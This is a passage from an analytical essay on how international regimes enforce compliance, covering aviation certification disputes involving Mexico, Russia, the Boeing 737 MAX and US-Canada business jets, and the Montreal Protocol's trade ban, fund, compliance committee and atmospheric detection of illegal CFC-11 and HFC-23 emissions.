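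Mexico needed both technical help from American experts, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and the pressure of frozen routes, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But its history suggests that a lack of know-how was the smaller part of the problem. The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in 2010 and restored its rating within four months. The Mexican government had fixed its oversight once and then let it decline again, so it probably knew what to do and had stopped funding the work when nobody was threatening its airlines.

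### Russia's leased aircraft

Russian airlines leased much of their Boeing and Airbus fleet from foreign companies, most of which had registered the aircraft in Bermuda or Ireland. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts. The owners asked for the return of several hundred aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, and recovered few. On 12 March Bermuda suspended its airworthiness certificates for aircraft that Russian airlines were flying, because its officials could no longer be sure the aircraft were safe. Two days later President Putin signed a law that let the airlines register the aircraft in Russia and fly them on Russian certificates.

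Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries at once, but many of the jets leased to Russian airlines were now on two registers. Russia had a great deal to gain from the breach, because its airlines could not have maintained service across the country's eleven time zones without those jets.

ICAO published a significant safety concern against Russia in June 2022. The convention also obliges the Council to report breaches to the members, and to report to the Assembly, where every member votes, when a state fails to correct a breach. The Assembly condemned Russia's conduct in autumn 2022, and Russia failed to win re-election to the Council then and again in 2025. These votes embarrassed Russia but did not lead it to return any aircraft.

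In April 2022 the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its list of banned carriers, and the FAA lowered Russia's safety rating to Category 2. Neither step had much effect on the airlines, because Europe and the United States had already closed their airspace to them over the war. Closing a market can punish a country only if its airlines still have access to that market.

The courts mostly decided who would bear the loss. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the owners had lost their aircraft when Russia banned the planes' export in March 2022, and that their war-risk insurers had to pay. AerCap, the largest leasing company, won just over $1 billion. It had already received $645 million from a Russian insurer in 2023 for 17 aircraft and some engines that Aeroflot, the Russian state airline, was using. Courts elsewhere could also detain the aircraft if they left Russia. In June 2022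 a court in Sri Lanka held an Aeroflot Airbus in Colombo for several days at an owner's request, and Aeroflot stopped flying there for a time.

Losing recognition therefore restricted where the jets could fly but did not force Russia to return them. Russia could keep using them because it has a large domestic market where its own certificates are enough. A small country whose airlines depend on international routes could not have done the same.

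### The Boeing 737 MAX

Article 33 covers visiting aircraft. If an airline buys a foreign-built aircraft and registers it at home, its own country's aviation authority must also approve the design by issuing a type certificate. Repeating every test would take years, so authorities usually examine part of the design and accept the original regulator's findings on the rest. The United States and the EU have formally agreed to accept many of each other's findings.

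The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Its new software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU followed a day later, while the FAA still saw no basis for doing so. Canada and then the United States grounded it on 13 March.

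That October, a panel of regulators from the United States and nine other jurisdictions reported that the FAA had received information about the software in fragments, so its staff never assessed the system as a whole. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Regulators abroad had accepted that work as the FAA's, so many countries were relying on one regulator's oversight. A second regulator reviewing the whole system might have questioned the software's reliance on a single sensor.

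The European regulator then refused to let the FAA approve Boeing's repairs on its behalf and reviewed the design itself. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020. Canada and the EU followed in January 2021 with their own conditions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

The change lasted beyond the MAX. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada used to "rubber-stamp" American aircraft and now goes through them "like a fine-tooth comb". Staff shortages have also lengthened the reviews. The FAA reconsidered how far manufacturers could certify their own aircraft. Mutual recognition survived, but it became slower and more expensive.

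### The threat to Canadian aircraft

One of those slower reviews became a trade dispute. Gulfstream, an American maker of business jets, wanted Canada to approve its G500, G600, G700 and G800. According to Gradek, the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, feared that the jets' fuel systems could freeze in extreme cold. The FAA had certified them under an exemption that let Gulfstream deal with the icing question later, and Transport Canada was reluctant to do the same.

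On 29 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States was decertifying the Global Express jets made by Bombardier, Gulfstream's Canadian rival, along with other Canadian-built aircraft. He also threatened a 50 per cent tariff on aircraft sold into the United States unless Canada approved the Gulfstreams, according to Xinhua's *Trump threatens to bar Canada's Bombardier jets from U.S. market* (2026). Gradek told Fortune (2026) that withdrawing certification for trade reasons would be unprecedented. According to the airline data company ch-aviation, regulators have very rarely suspended a type certificate, and generally only after serious crashes.

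Carrying out the threat would have hurt many Americans, because owners would have had to ground their aircraft. By ch-aviation's count, the United States had 2,955 Bombardier aircraft on its register, nearly all of them business jets, and more than 1,300 other aircraft that Bombardier once made or that were built in Canada. Vasile noted in *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G500, G600* that the FAA took no action against any Canadian certificate.

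Canada nevertheless approved the G500 and G600 in mid-February, after a wait of about six years, and the G700 and G800 on 23 February. Gulfstream still had until the end of 2026 to meet the FAA's own condition on the G700 and G800, which was to prove that the fuel system worked properly where ice might form, according to Medicine Hat News (2026). Canada's transport minister denied that American pressure had influenced the approvals. Gradek thinks the threat changed Transport Canada's position, and the timing makes that likely.

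The approvals do not prove that the jets are unsafe or that Canada's doubts were honest. Trump said that Canada had blocked Gulfstream for ten years to protect Bombardier. The ten-year figure cannot be right, because the FAA certified the first of the four models only in 2018. But European regulators had already approved the G800, and a government that wanted to protect Bombardier would have given the same explanation about ice. An outsider cannot easily tell a cautious regulator from a protectionist one, so any government can accuse another of bad faith.

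If Gradek is right, the power to withhold recognition had opposite effects in Mexico and Canada. It pushed Mexico to meet an international standard, but it led Canada's regulator to drop a technical objection before anyone had resolved it, for fear of losing the American market. The cases differed in the reason for the threat. The FAA measured Mexico against ICAO's standards and said how it could regain its rating, whereas the White House tied the status of Canadian aircraft to the sale of American ones.

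The second threat had even less to do with safety. On 7 September 2026, during a tariff dispute, Trump said that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States and that foreign companies wanting the American market "must build here". Six weeks later, at a rally in Kansas, he dropped the idea. He no longer saw Bombardier as a purely Canadian company, according to Reynolds (2026), in *Trump walks back threat to ban Bombardier sales in U.S.*

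## The Montreal Protocol: trade limits and payments

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 also agreed to block imports from countries outside the treaty. Unlike the White House, which chose its targets and changed its terms as it went along, they wrote down in advance which goods they would refuse, from which countries, and how those countries could escape the ban.

The treaty covers chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and did not burn, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents. They are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees the chlorine that destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts. A few large firms, led by DuPont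 in the United States and ICI in Britain, made most of the world's supply. A country that stopped production bore the whole cost but shared the benefit with everyone. Countries that carried on could take over its customers, so each country that gave up CFCs made them more profitable for the rest. The fishing states did not face this temptation.

Members have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

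### Limits on production and consumption

The Protocol limits both how much of a chemical a country produces and how much it consumes, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore consumes 70. Suppose the treaty halves both figures, to 50 and 35. If it limited only production, the country could still export 50 tonnes while its refrigerator makers imported 70 from a country outside the treaty, and consumption would stay at 70. If it limited only consumption, the country could stop importing, and its chemical firm could keep making 100 tonnes and export 65 of them. Barrett points out that the distinction would not matter if every country had joined. While some stay out, the consumption limit keeps production from moving to them.

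Developing countries got more time to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (chemicals for fighting fires) per person when the treaty took effect in 1989. This puts 147 members on the slower schedule and 51 on the faster one, according to a World Bank working paper, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023). Both groups must reach the same end point, apart from a few exemptions for essential uses.

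| Chemical | Main use | Zero in developed countries | Zero in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | refrigerants, spray cans | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | solvent | 1996 | 2015 |
| Methyl bromide | pesticide | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | replacement for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which in turn replaced HCFCs, do not damage it but strongly warm the climate. In 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to cut HFCs too, though not to zero.

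The delays gave some governments a chance to raise their own limits. In 2007 members agreed to base each developing country's HCFC limits on what it would produce and consume in 2009 and 2010, so a government that let consumption rise in those years got a larger allowance.

The limits in the table are much stricter than those of 1987, when developed countries promised only to halve their CFCs. Members need an amendment to add a new chemical, which binds only the states that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, they adopt an adjustment, which takes effect automatically for all members, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains. The treaty allows adjustments by a two-thirds vote, but members have always reached consensus.

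Adjustments bind every member years sooner than amendments do. It took until 2012 for every member to ratify the London Amendment of 1990, and 25 of the 198 members had still not ratified the Kigali Amendment by July 2026. The 2007 adjustment, by contrast, brought forward the HCFC phase-out in developing countries by ten years without any new ratifications. A government that joins therefore accepts limits that have not yet been set. It can withdraw if they become too strict, but it would then face the ban on trade with non-members.

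### The ban on trade with outsiders

Members may not trade the controlled chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. The original text gave members three years from its entry into force to list these products. Members that did not object to the list then had one more year to stop importing the products from outsiders. A country that stays out can avoid these restrictions by submitting data that prove it keeps to the limits anyway.

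Negotiators had also planned to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* lists a decision from the fifth meeting of members on whether such a ban was feasible. According to Barrett, experts found the ban impractical because customs officers cannot see how a factory cleaned a circuit board, and members never adopted it.

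The trade ban applies separately to each chemical. A state that ratified the Protocol but not the London Amendment counted as an outsider for methyl chloroform, so every amendment created new pressure to join.

Negotiators later disagreed about what the trade ban was for. Some thought its main purpose was to bring as many countries as possible into the treaty. Others thought it was mainly meant to stop chemical production from moving to non-members, and that wider membership was a side effect.

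Barrett's argument depends on the ban serving both purposes at once. An outsider that expects the ban weighs its savings on cheap CFCs against the exports it would lose. Suppose it saves 3 a year by staying out and earns 10 a year by exporting refrigerators and air conditioners evenly across the world's markets. If members make up a fifth of those markets, the ban costs it 2, and it stays out. If they make up two-fifths, the ban costs it 4, and it joins. Every country that joins closes another market to those still outside.

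As in the fishing example, a threat to restrict trade works only if members would really close their markets, which usually harms them too. The Protocol's members, unusually, had reason to do so even if this persuaded no outsider to join. If they had kept importing CFC refrigerators, their own manufacturers, who had to use more expensive substitutes, would have lost sales to foreign rivals, and the ozone layer would have gained little because production would have moved abroad. In Barrett's view, members' own interest in closing their markets made the threat credible enough to change states' behaviour without being carried out. Members first suspended a country's trading rights in November 2025, when they barred North Korea, a member in breach rather than an outsider, from trade in HCFCs.

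The speed of ratification fits the argument less well. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that developing countries took an average of 6.9 years to ratify the original Protocol, and developed countries 4.7. Some of that is ordinary legislative delay, and the treaty had no force before 1989, but a government that feared losing important export markets would probably have hurried. Many of the latecomers had few refrigerators to export, so they had little to lose from the ban. They also produced little or nothing that could damage the ozone layer, so their delay did the treaty almost no harm.

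### Trade agreements and ratification

Lundberg and colleagues tested whether trade gives states a reason to ratify. They asked whether countries ratified the Protocol's four amendments of the 1990s sooner once they had signed regional trade agreements. They left out the original Protocol because most countries had joined it before any trade agreement mentioned ozone. They counted 44 regional trade agreements that require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. The first, in 1994, were the North American Free Trade Agreement and a pact among states in eastern and southern Africa.

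For each amendment, they estimated how much one more trade agreement raised a country's chance of ratifying in a given year, and how much an ozone clause added to that. The two ends of each range below come from two different statistical methods.

| Amendment | One more trade agreement | One more ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
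| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

Every estimate is positive, but the ranges for the clauses are very wide. One method compares countries with each other, controlling for income and region, and its estimate of the clauses' effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The paper's preferred method controls for all fixed differences between countries and for calendar year, and finds large, statistically significant effects. But each country's data end in the year it ratifies, and its number of trade agreements can only grow, so ratification always coincides with the country's highest count, which may exaggerate the effect. A government might also have signed both trade agreements and environmental amendments because it was opening up to the world. The study is some evidence that trade ties speed up ratification, but it does not establish how much of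 the Protocol's membership the trade ban explains.

It also tracked countries for three years after they signed a trade agreement. On average, their CFC use rose relative to their limits by about 980 tonnes, weighted for ozone damage, though they stayed within those limits. This did not happen where the agreement had an ozone clause, whether or not the clause was enforceable through the agreement's dispute procedure. It is unsurprising that enforceability made no difference, since most of these countries were already doing better than the Protocol required and had little reason to fear punishment for a breach.

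### Other reasons to join

Barrett concedes that the conditions for protecting the ozone layer were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harms every country, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would bring Americans benefits worth more than a hundred times its cost, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and that the benefits would exceed the cost even if the United States made the cuts alone. For the richest countries, cutting CFCs may therefore not have been a prisoner's dilemma. This reasoning applies much less to the rest of the world. Many developing countries lie in the tropics, where ozone has thinned least, and their governments had more urgent health problems to pay for.

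The low cost of substitutes is harder to separate from the treaty. In 1987 several uses of CFCs had no commercial replacement, and governments signed without knowing what future ones would cost. The later smuggling of CFCs suggests that they stayed cheaper than the substitutes for years. If a replacement had been as cheap as CFCs in 1987, no firm would have gained by cheating and the trade ban would have been unnecessary. Barrett sees the Protocol's targets mainly as a way to force the change to substitutes, and thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

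The chemical firms eventually helped the negotiators. As Barrett notes, the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to develop and sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. DuPont had largely given up its search for substitutes around 1980, when American regulation began to look unlikely, and came out in favour of international limits in 1986. This suggests that the firms responded to the prospect of regulation rather than creating it.

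The chemical producers' interests also support Barrett's argument more than they challenge it. A firm that had invested in a more expensive substitute would lose customers to any foreign producer still selling CFCs, so it wanted the rules to bind its competitors and trade limits to keep out the products of those that refused. Governments therefore had a domestic industry with a reason to insist on the trade ban. By contrast, when the United States imposes a tariff on steel, American companies that buy steel lobby against it.

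None of this was enough to make China and India join. Both could expect their use of refrigerators to grow enormously, and meeting that demand with CFCs would have offset much of the rich countries' cuts. Like Russia's airlines, their manufacturers had a large home market to fall back on, so closing foreign markets hurt them less than it would have hurt a small exporter. They held out for money, and in 1990 members meeting in London agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By the time of the London meeting, the threat of trade limits had been in the treaty for three years without bringing in either country. It may still have strengthened the case for accepting the money, but the payments look like the deciding factor for the two largest developing countries.

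### How the Fund pays

The Fund covers developing countries' incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of doing without the controlled chemicals. A refrigerator factory can claim the cost of converting its production line, but not the cost of a new building it would have built anyway. A partly foreign-owned enterprise cannot claim the foreign owners' share of the costs. Paying only incremental costs keeps firms from profiting from the payments. Under the Kyoto Protocol's system of tradable credits, by contrast, some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from destroying a by-product as from selling the refrigerant.

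Developed countries contribute according to the scale that sets their United Nations dues, and no country pays more than 22 per cent of the total. An executive committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries approves projects and releases the money in instalments as each country carries out its plan. In HCFC plans, the last tenth of the money for refrigeration repair arrives only in the final year, which gives governments a reason to finish. By the end of 2025 the committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2026).

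Donors could easily afford these side payments. Even the largest budget, for 2024 to 2026, totaled $965 million across all donors.

### The 2026 replenishment

Members refill the Fund every three years, after the panel has estimated what developing countries need to meet their next deadlines. In May 2026 the panel put the need for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. Before members met in Kigali in November, it lowered the range to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Members agreed on $695 million, the Ozone Secretariat reported, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier rounds. The total is between 41 and 57 per cent of the panel's revised estimate, and the new contributions are the smallest since the Fund's first three years.

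Donors had already made the case for a low figure. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, an account of the previous year's meeting by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), noted that the United States had repeatedly called the last replenishment too high and doubted that the committee would approve much more than half of it. In July 2026 the United States and Australia argued that the earlier budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained about how much was left over.

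They had some grounds. The panel based its figures on each country's official baseline, not its current use, and many countries use less than they are allowed. China and India, the developing countries with HFC factories in the panel's estimate, already produce well below their first limits. The panel also assumed that all 19 developing countries yet to ratify the Kigali Amendment would do so by 2029. When Japan questioned this assumption, the panel admitted it was optimistic. But the unspent money may still be needed, because most HFC plans are at an early stage, and a government that has only just had its plan approved cannot yet spend much.

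Part of the gap comes from timing. For HFCs, the panel's May estimate for 2027 to 2029 ranged from $702 million to $1.053 billion. Most of that range came from two ways of dividing the same work among the next three rounds, so donors who pay less now may have to pay more later.

The risk to compliance depends on which deadlines the money must help countries meet. Ten countries, among them India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, must freeze their HFCs by 1 January 2028. The other developing countries must cut theirs by 10 per cent by 1 January 2029. All developing countries must cut HCFCs by 97.5 per cent by 1 January 2030. In May the panel put the cost of phasing out HCFCs at $451 million to $573 million, and of national ozone offices and other standing work at $129 million. If the committee funded both in full, it would have at most $115 million left for HFCs, and possibly nothing.

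Few large countries are likely to miss the first HFC deadlines for that reason, since they start with room to spare. Small countries are more exposed because, however little refrigerant they use, they need customs controls, a licensing system and trained technicians, which cost almost as much in Samoa as in a country many times its size. When Cuba, Lesotho and Micronesia raised this in July 2026, the panel confirmed that even its own estimates left little for anything beyond fixed costs and training.

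The treaty connects payment with compliance. In 1990 members added a clause under which a developing country may notify the Secretariat if it cannot meet its limits because promised money or technology has not arrived. The other members may not start proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do. A donor that underpays therefore weakens its own right to complain. Because of this clause, the Secretariat's assurance that the package gives "continued and adequate support" will matter if a country later says it lacked funds.

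A shortfall would probably harm the later cuts more than the first ones. An air conditioner sold in 2028 will need refrigerant for ten or fifteen years, so a country that postpones converting its factories builds up demand for HFCs just as its limits tighten. Most developing countries must cut HFCs by 30 per cent by 2035, and the panel already expects them to need between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion from 2030 to 2032.

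## The Montreal Protocol: how cheating was found and handled

The ban on trade with outsiders and the Fund's payments both rely on figures that governments report about themselves. Every member must tell the Ozone Secretariat each year how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported, and the treaty created no inspectorate to check the reports. A government can hide a breach by leaving it out of its report, and a government that does not know how much its refrigerator makers use may not report at all.

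### The Implementation Committee

The 1987 treaty included only a short article on members that broke the limits, which postponed the question of what should happen to them. The United States had proposed a detailed procedure late in the talks, but some Europeans suspected it was a tactic to clutter the agenda. Members adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and the final one in 1992. By then American support had cooled, according to *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996), the first independent study of how the system worked. American officials did not want a body that could find the United States in breach over its payments to the Fund. Countries that doubted they could meet the limits also preferred a weak procedure.

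Patrick Széll, who chaired the group that drafted the protocol's non-compliance procedure, concluded that the stricter a treaty's obligations are, the weaker its supervision tends to be. This complicates the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Such agreements may well need it, but deep obligations also make governments reluctant to accept it.

An Implementation Committee of ten member states reviews possible breaches. Its members serve two-year terms and are split roughly evenly between rich and developing countries. Any country in the treaty can report another or itself, and the Secretariat can also raise a case. The Committee questions the government concerned and recommends a response, and the full meeting of treaty members decides. In order of severity, the meeting can offer money and technical help, issue a formal caution, or suspend the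 country's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade.

The Committee was meant to solve problems more than to assign blame, and it worked that way in its early years. Up to the end of 1995, every case it heard about the limits on chemicals was brought by the country having trouble meeting them. The Committee never raised Italy and Portugal's persistent failure to pay their shares of the Fund. It published its reports but kept campaign groups out of its meetings because it feared that outsiders would inhibit frank discussion.

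### Countries that sent no data

The main bans took effect in rich countries only from 1994, so the Committee spent its first years trying to get missing figures. It dealt with 16 cases of persistent failure to report, nine in 1993 and seven in 1994, and invited each government to explain itself in person. In eight cases, the government brought the figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. A scheduled meeting and the prospect of embarrassment were apparently enough for officials who could easily obtain the figures.

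Mauritania needed more pressure before it reported its data. In 1994 members decided to cut off money to developing countries that had not reported their baseline figures within a year of the Fund approving their national programmes. The treaty uses these figures to calculate each country's limits. Mauritania sent nothing, and the Committee recommended withdrawing its status as a developing country under the treaty, which would have ended the Fund's support. The figures arrived within days, before members could adopt the decision. Since the rules allowed estimates, Mauritania could probably have sent something much earlier.

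Victor is careful not to overstate this. The threat covered baseline figures but not annual ones, and in 1995 about half the members had not reported their 1993 data. For most developing countries, grants to collect the numbers helped more than pressure from the Committee, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Reporting has since improved, and by the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 members had reported their 2024 data, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025).

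Complete figures may still be wrong. During the years that Victor studied, neither the Committee nor any member formally questioned the accuracy of a figure. In 1995 the reported figures put five developing countries above the per-person limit for the slower schedule. Kuwait then reported a typographical error in its halon data, Lebanon disputed the population statistics, and both dropped back below the limit.

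Members can still correct old figures, though they must now justify the change to the Committee. Eleven countries did so in November 2025. Nigeria's revision doubled its recorded HFC use for 2020 to 2022, the years that help set its future limits. The increase may be an honest correction of poor early records, and Brazil revised its figure down. But governments have a reason to look harder for missing imports than for double counting.

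### Russia and its neighbours, 1995

On 1 January 1996 developed countries had to stop using almost all CFCs. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine counted as developed, although their economies were still emerging from communism, so they had no right to the slower schedule or the Fund's money. In 1995 Russia, on behalf of all five, asked the full meeting of members for five more years. Members sent the request to the Committee, which treated it as a separate admission by each country that it would break the rules.

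The Committee refused to change the limits for the five countries. It thought Poland and Bulgaria might still meet the deadline. It told the other three to submit plans for returning to compliance, found the plans inadequate, and asked for more technical detail and a clearer political commitment. While a country was carrying out an agreed plan, the other members would pay less attention to its formal breach. The Committee also set aside the three countries' debts to the Fund, which made up about half of the $119 million that members owed, partly to avoid discouraging them from coming forward.

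The Committee's influence came from its role in funding. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, was willing to pay for converting factories in the three countries but waited for the Committee to approve the countries' plans. Later payments also depended on settling any questions the Committee raised. Russia had ignored repeated requests for even an estimate of its baseline, but it supplied the full figures once the Committee refused to approve its plan without them.

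Exports were harder to settle. Russia was the only large CFC producer in the former Soviet Union and wanted to earn hard currency by selling recycled chemicals abroad. The Committee proposed banning some exports from Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. Belarus and Ukraine, which produced none of the chemicals, agreed, but Russia objected. Members then adopted vaguer wording, which stopped Russia from exporting through other former Soviet republics but did not clearly forbid direct sales to developing countries. They recorded the decision as a consensus, with Russia dissenting. Victor calls the decision arguably the regime's first substantial trade sanction. He expected other countries' import controls to matter more than Russia's lax export controls. Nobody outside Russia could check its production figures.

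### CFC-11

According to members' reports, the world had stopped producing CFCs by the start of 2010. Air measurements later showed that someone was still making CFC-11, a gas used to blow insulating foam. *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American weather and ocean agency NOAA, sets out the evidence.

Old foam and cooling equipment leak CFC-11 for decades, so emissions do not stop when production does. Scientists estimate emissions from the total in the atmosphere. For example, if the air holds 5,000 gigagrams of the gas (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes) and sunlight destroys 2 per cent each year, the total would fall by 100 gigagrams a year without emissions. If it falls by only 50, factories, foam and old equipment must have released the other 50. If the fall then slows to 35 a year, emissions have risen to 65. The real calculation also has to allow for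 winds and changes in how fast the gas breaks down, so the estimates have wide margins of error.

Two networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. With production reportedly over, its concentration should have fallen faster after 2010, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. In 2016 scientists at conferences were still asking whether emissions or changes in the atmosphere were responsible. In a 2018 paper they concluded that emissions had risen, which suggested new, unreported production.

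The remote sites could not show where the gas came from. To locate the source, scientists used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, which sometimes receive polluted air from the Asian mainland. When the concentration at a station jumped, they used wind records to trace the air's path and calculated what emissions along it would explain the jump. In 2019 they reported that much of the increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

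| Period | World (gigagrams a year) | Eastern China (gigagrams a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| During: 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| After: 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounts for about 7 of the 13 gigagrams by which yearly world emissions rose. Nobody has located the source of the other half or so, because there are too few monitoring stations to trace it. The margins of error are wide, so the unexplained share could be well above or below half.

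Leaks from old foam could not explain the Chinese emissions. Manufacturers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another gas, CFC-12, along with it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This pattern would be expected if factories had started making CFC-11 and then stopped, because foam keeps leaking the gas after production ends.

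The Chinese government and industry acted against the illegal trade once the findings were public, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen below their earlier level. Members did not suspend anyone's trading rights. The exposure probably helped, but part of the fall may have come before the scientists published, since production seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018.

The slowdown was first published about five years after it began. The patient government in the fishing example would still have kept to its quota despite that delay. But the people who decided to make CFC-11 were presumably factory owners, who may not have expected to be in the same business five years later.

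NOAA estimates that the unreported production also added between 90 and 725 gigagrams to the stock of CFC-11 in the world's foam and equipment, which will leak out slowly. World emissions in 2019 may still have been 2 to 24 gigagrams higher than without the breach, and some production may have continued. Even so, the extra gas should add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine in the atmosphere, and a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery has probably been avoided.

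### HFC-23

A second gap between reports and measurements has lasted longer. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and over a century a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions in 2023 exceeded the reported amount by 9.6 to 13.3 gigagrams, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). That is equivalent to 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

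The Protocol's scientific panel traces 30 to 50 per cent of the unexplained emissions to eastern China. At the November 2025 meeting, Chinese delegates described their work with researchers at home and abroad to find the sources and asked what more they could do. They also asked why other members were not investigating their own territory and why the United States had delayed publishing its HFC-23 data. These were reasonable questions, since at least half of the unexplained emissions came from outside eastern China. But China accounted for 79 per cent of the HFC-23 that members reported generating in 2023, so small errors in its figures matter more than large ones elsewhere.

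The gap opened around 2015, the year the market for Kyoto credits for destroying HFC-23 ended. Factories that had been burning the gas for the credits would then have lost that incentive. The Protocol's technology panel noted the coincidence but warned that any link would be speculative.

Members could act more easily on CFC-11 than on HFC-23. Any new production of CFC-11 for foam broke the rules, so evidence of production was evidence of a breach. HFC-23 forms in factories that operate lawfully, often making HCFC-22 as an ingredient for other chemicals, a use that the limits do not cover. A high HFC-23 reading could mean that a factory has concealed emissions, that its equipment is faulty, or that its estimates are poor.

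Members have responded cautiously. In November 2025 one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the final decision did not mention eastern China. A year later, the Ozone Secretariat reported that the discrepancy persisted and that members had adopted another decision encouraging them to share measurements voluntarily and asking the scientific panel for further analysis.

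### What air measurement cannot show

Air samples can show that a gas is coming from a province, but not which factory is releasing it. Someone with legal authority in Shandong or Hebei still had to find the sites and close them. The outcome therefore depended on the Chinese government, which other members could embarrass but whose enforcement work they could not do themselves. The measurements also could not show whether Chinese officials had known about the production.

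Small breaches are also hard to detect. The margin of error on world emissions of CFC-11 is about 10 gigagrams, so a plant that leaked one gigagram a year would not show up in the global figures. Gas sealed inside new foam is not measured until it leaks.

The largest weakness is geographic coverage. Even with stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists could make reliable estimates only for eastern China, home to about 35 per cent of the country's people. Emissions from a factory in a region without stations might go unnoticed, or might show up in the global total without anyone being able to trace them.

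Members know this but have been slow to fix it. In 2025 they had a list of ten locations in five regions, and they gave the Secretariat $100,000 to keep assessing candidate sites. In November 2026, after discussing who would pay for the stations, share the data and be liable, they failed to agree on a decision. Governments have some reason to hesitate, because a station may expose factories in the country that hosts it.

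Despite these limits, the ozone treaty has an advantage that a rule on AI training would lack. Gas from a hidden factory drifts across borders, where other countries can measure it.

### North Korea

North Korea, which received the Protocol's most severe penalty, had reported its own breach. It admitted exceeding its HCFC limits in 2019 and agreed on a plan to return to compliance in 2023. It first deviated from the plan in 2021, when it produced 24.81 tonnes, weighted for ozone damage, against a limit of 24.80. In 2023 the plan allowed no production and 33.20 tonnes of consumption, but North Korea reported producing 24.77 tonnes and consuming 57.76. It exceeded both limits again in 2024, by smaller margins.

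Members warned North Korea in three decisions that they might cut off its supplies. The Committee and the Secretariat repeatedly asked for an explanation and a revised plan, but received neither. North Korea sent no delegation to the November 2025 meeting, where members suspended all HCFC trade between it and other members until it returns to compliance. Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that members adopted this first suspension without any real debate.

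The same meeting treated Mali far more gently, although Mali had consumed more than four times its HFC limit in 2024. Mali had replied to the Committee that its baseline figures were wrong, so members continued its aid and gave it until March 2026 to send either better data or a plan. North Korea seems to have lost its trading rights mainly because it stopped answering.

The suspension could end one of North Korea's two breaches, its excess consumption. In 2024 the country consumed 51.43 tonnes and produced 21.61, so net imports supplied more than half of what it used. If other members do stop selling and production stays the same, consumption will fall to about 22 tonnes, well within the 50.7 its plan allowed for 2024. Production would still be above the limit, and a trade ban gives the country's factories a reason to make more.

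The case also shows a weakness in relying on self-reported data. If North Korea had reported false figures that matched its plan, members would have had little basis for a penalty, and quantities this small would be hard to detect in the air. The makers of the illegal CFC-11 reported nothing, and no country lost any rights because of them. A government that considers both cases might decide that lying is safer. But North Korea could probably have kept its trading rights without lying, by sending the Committee a credible plan, as other members in breach have done.

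### The dispute over committee seats

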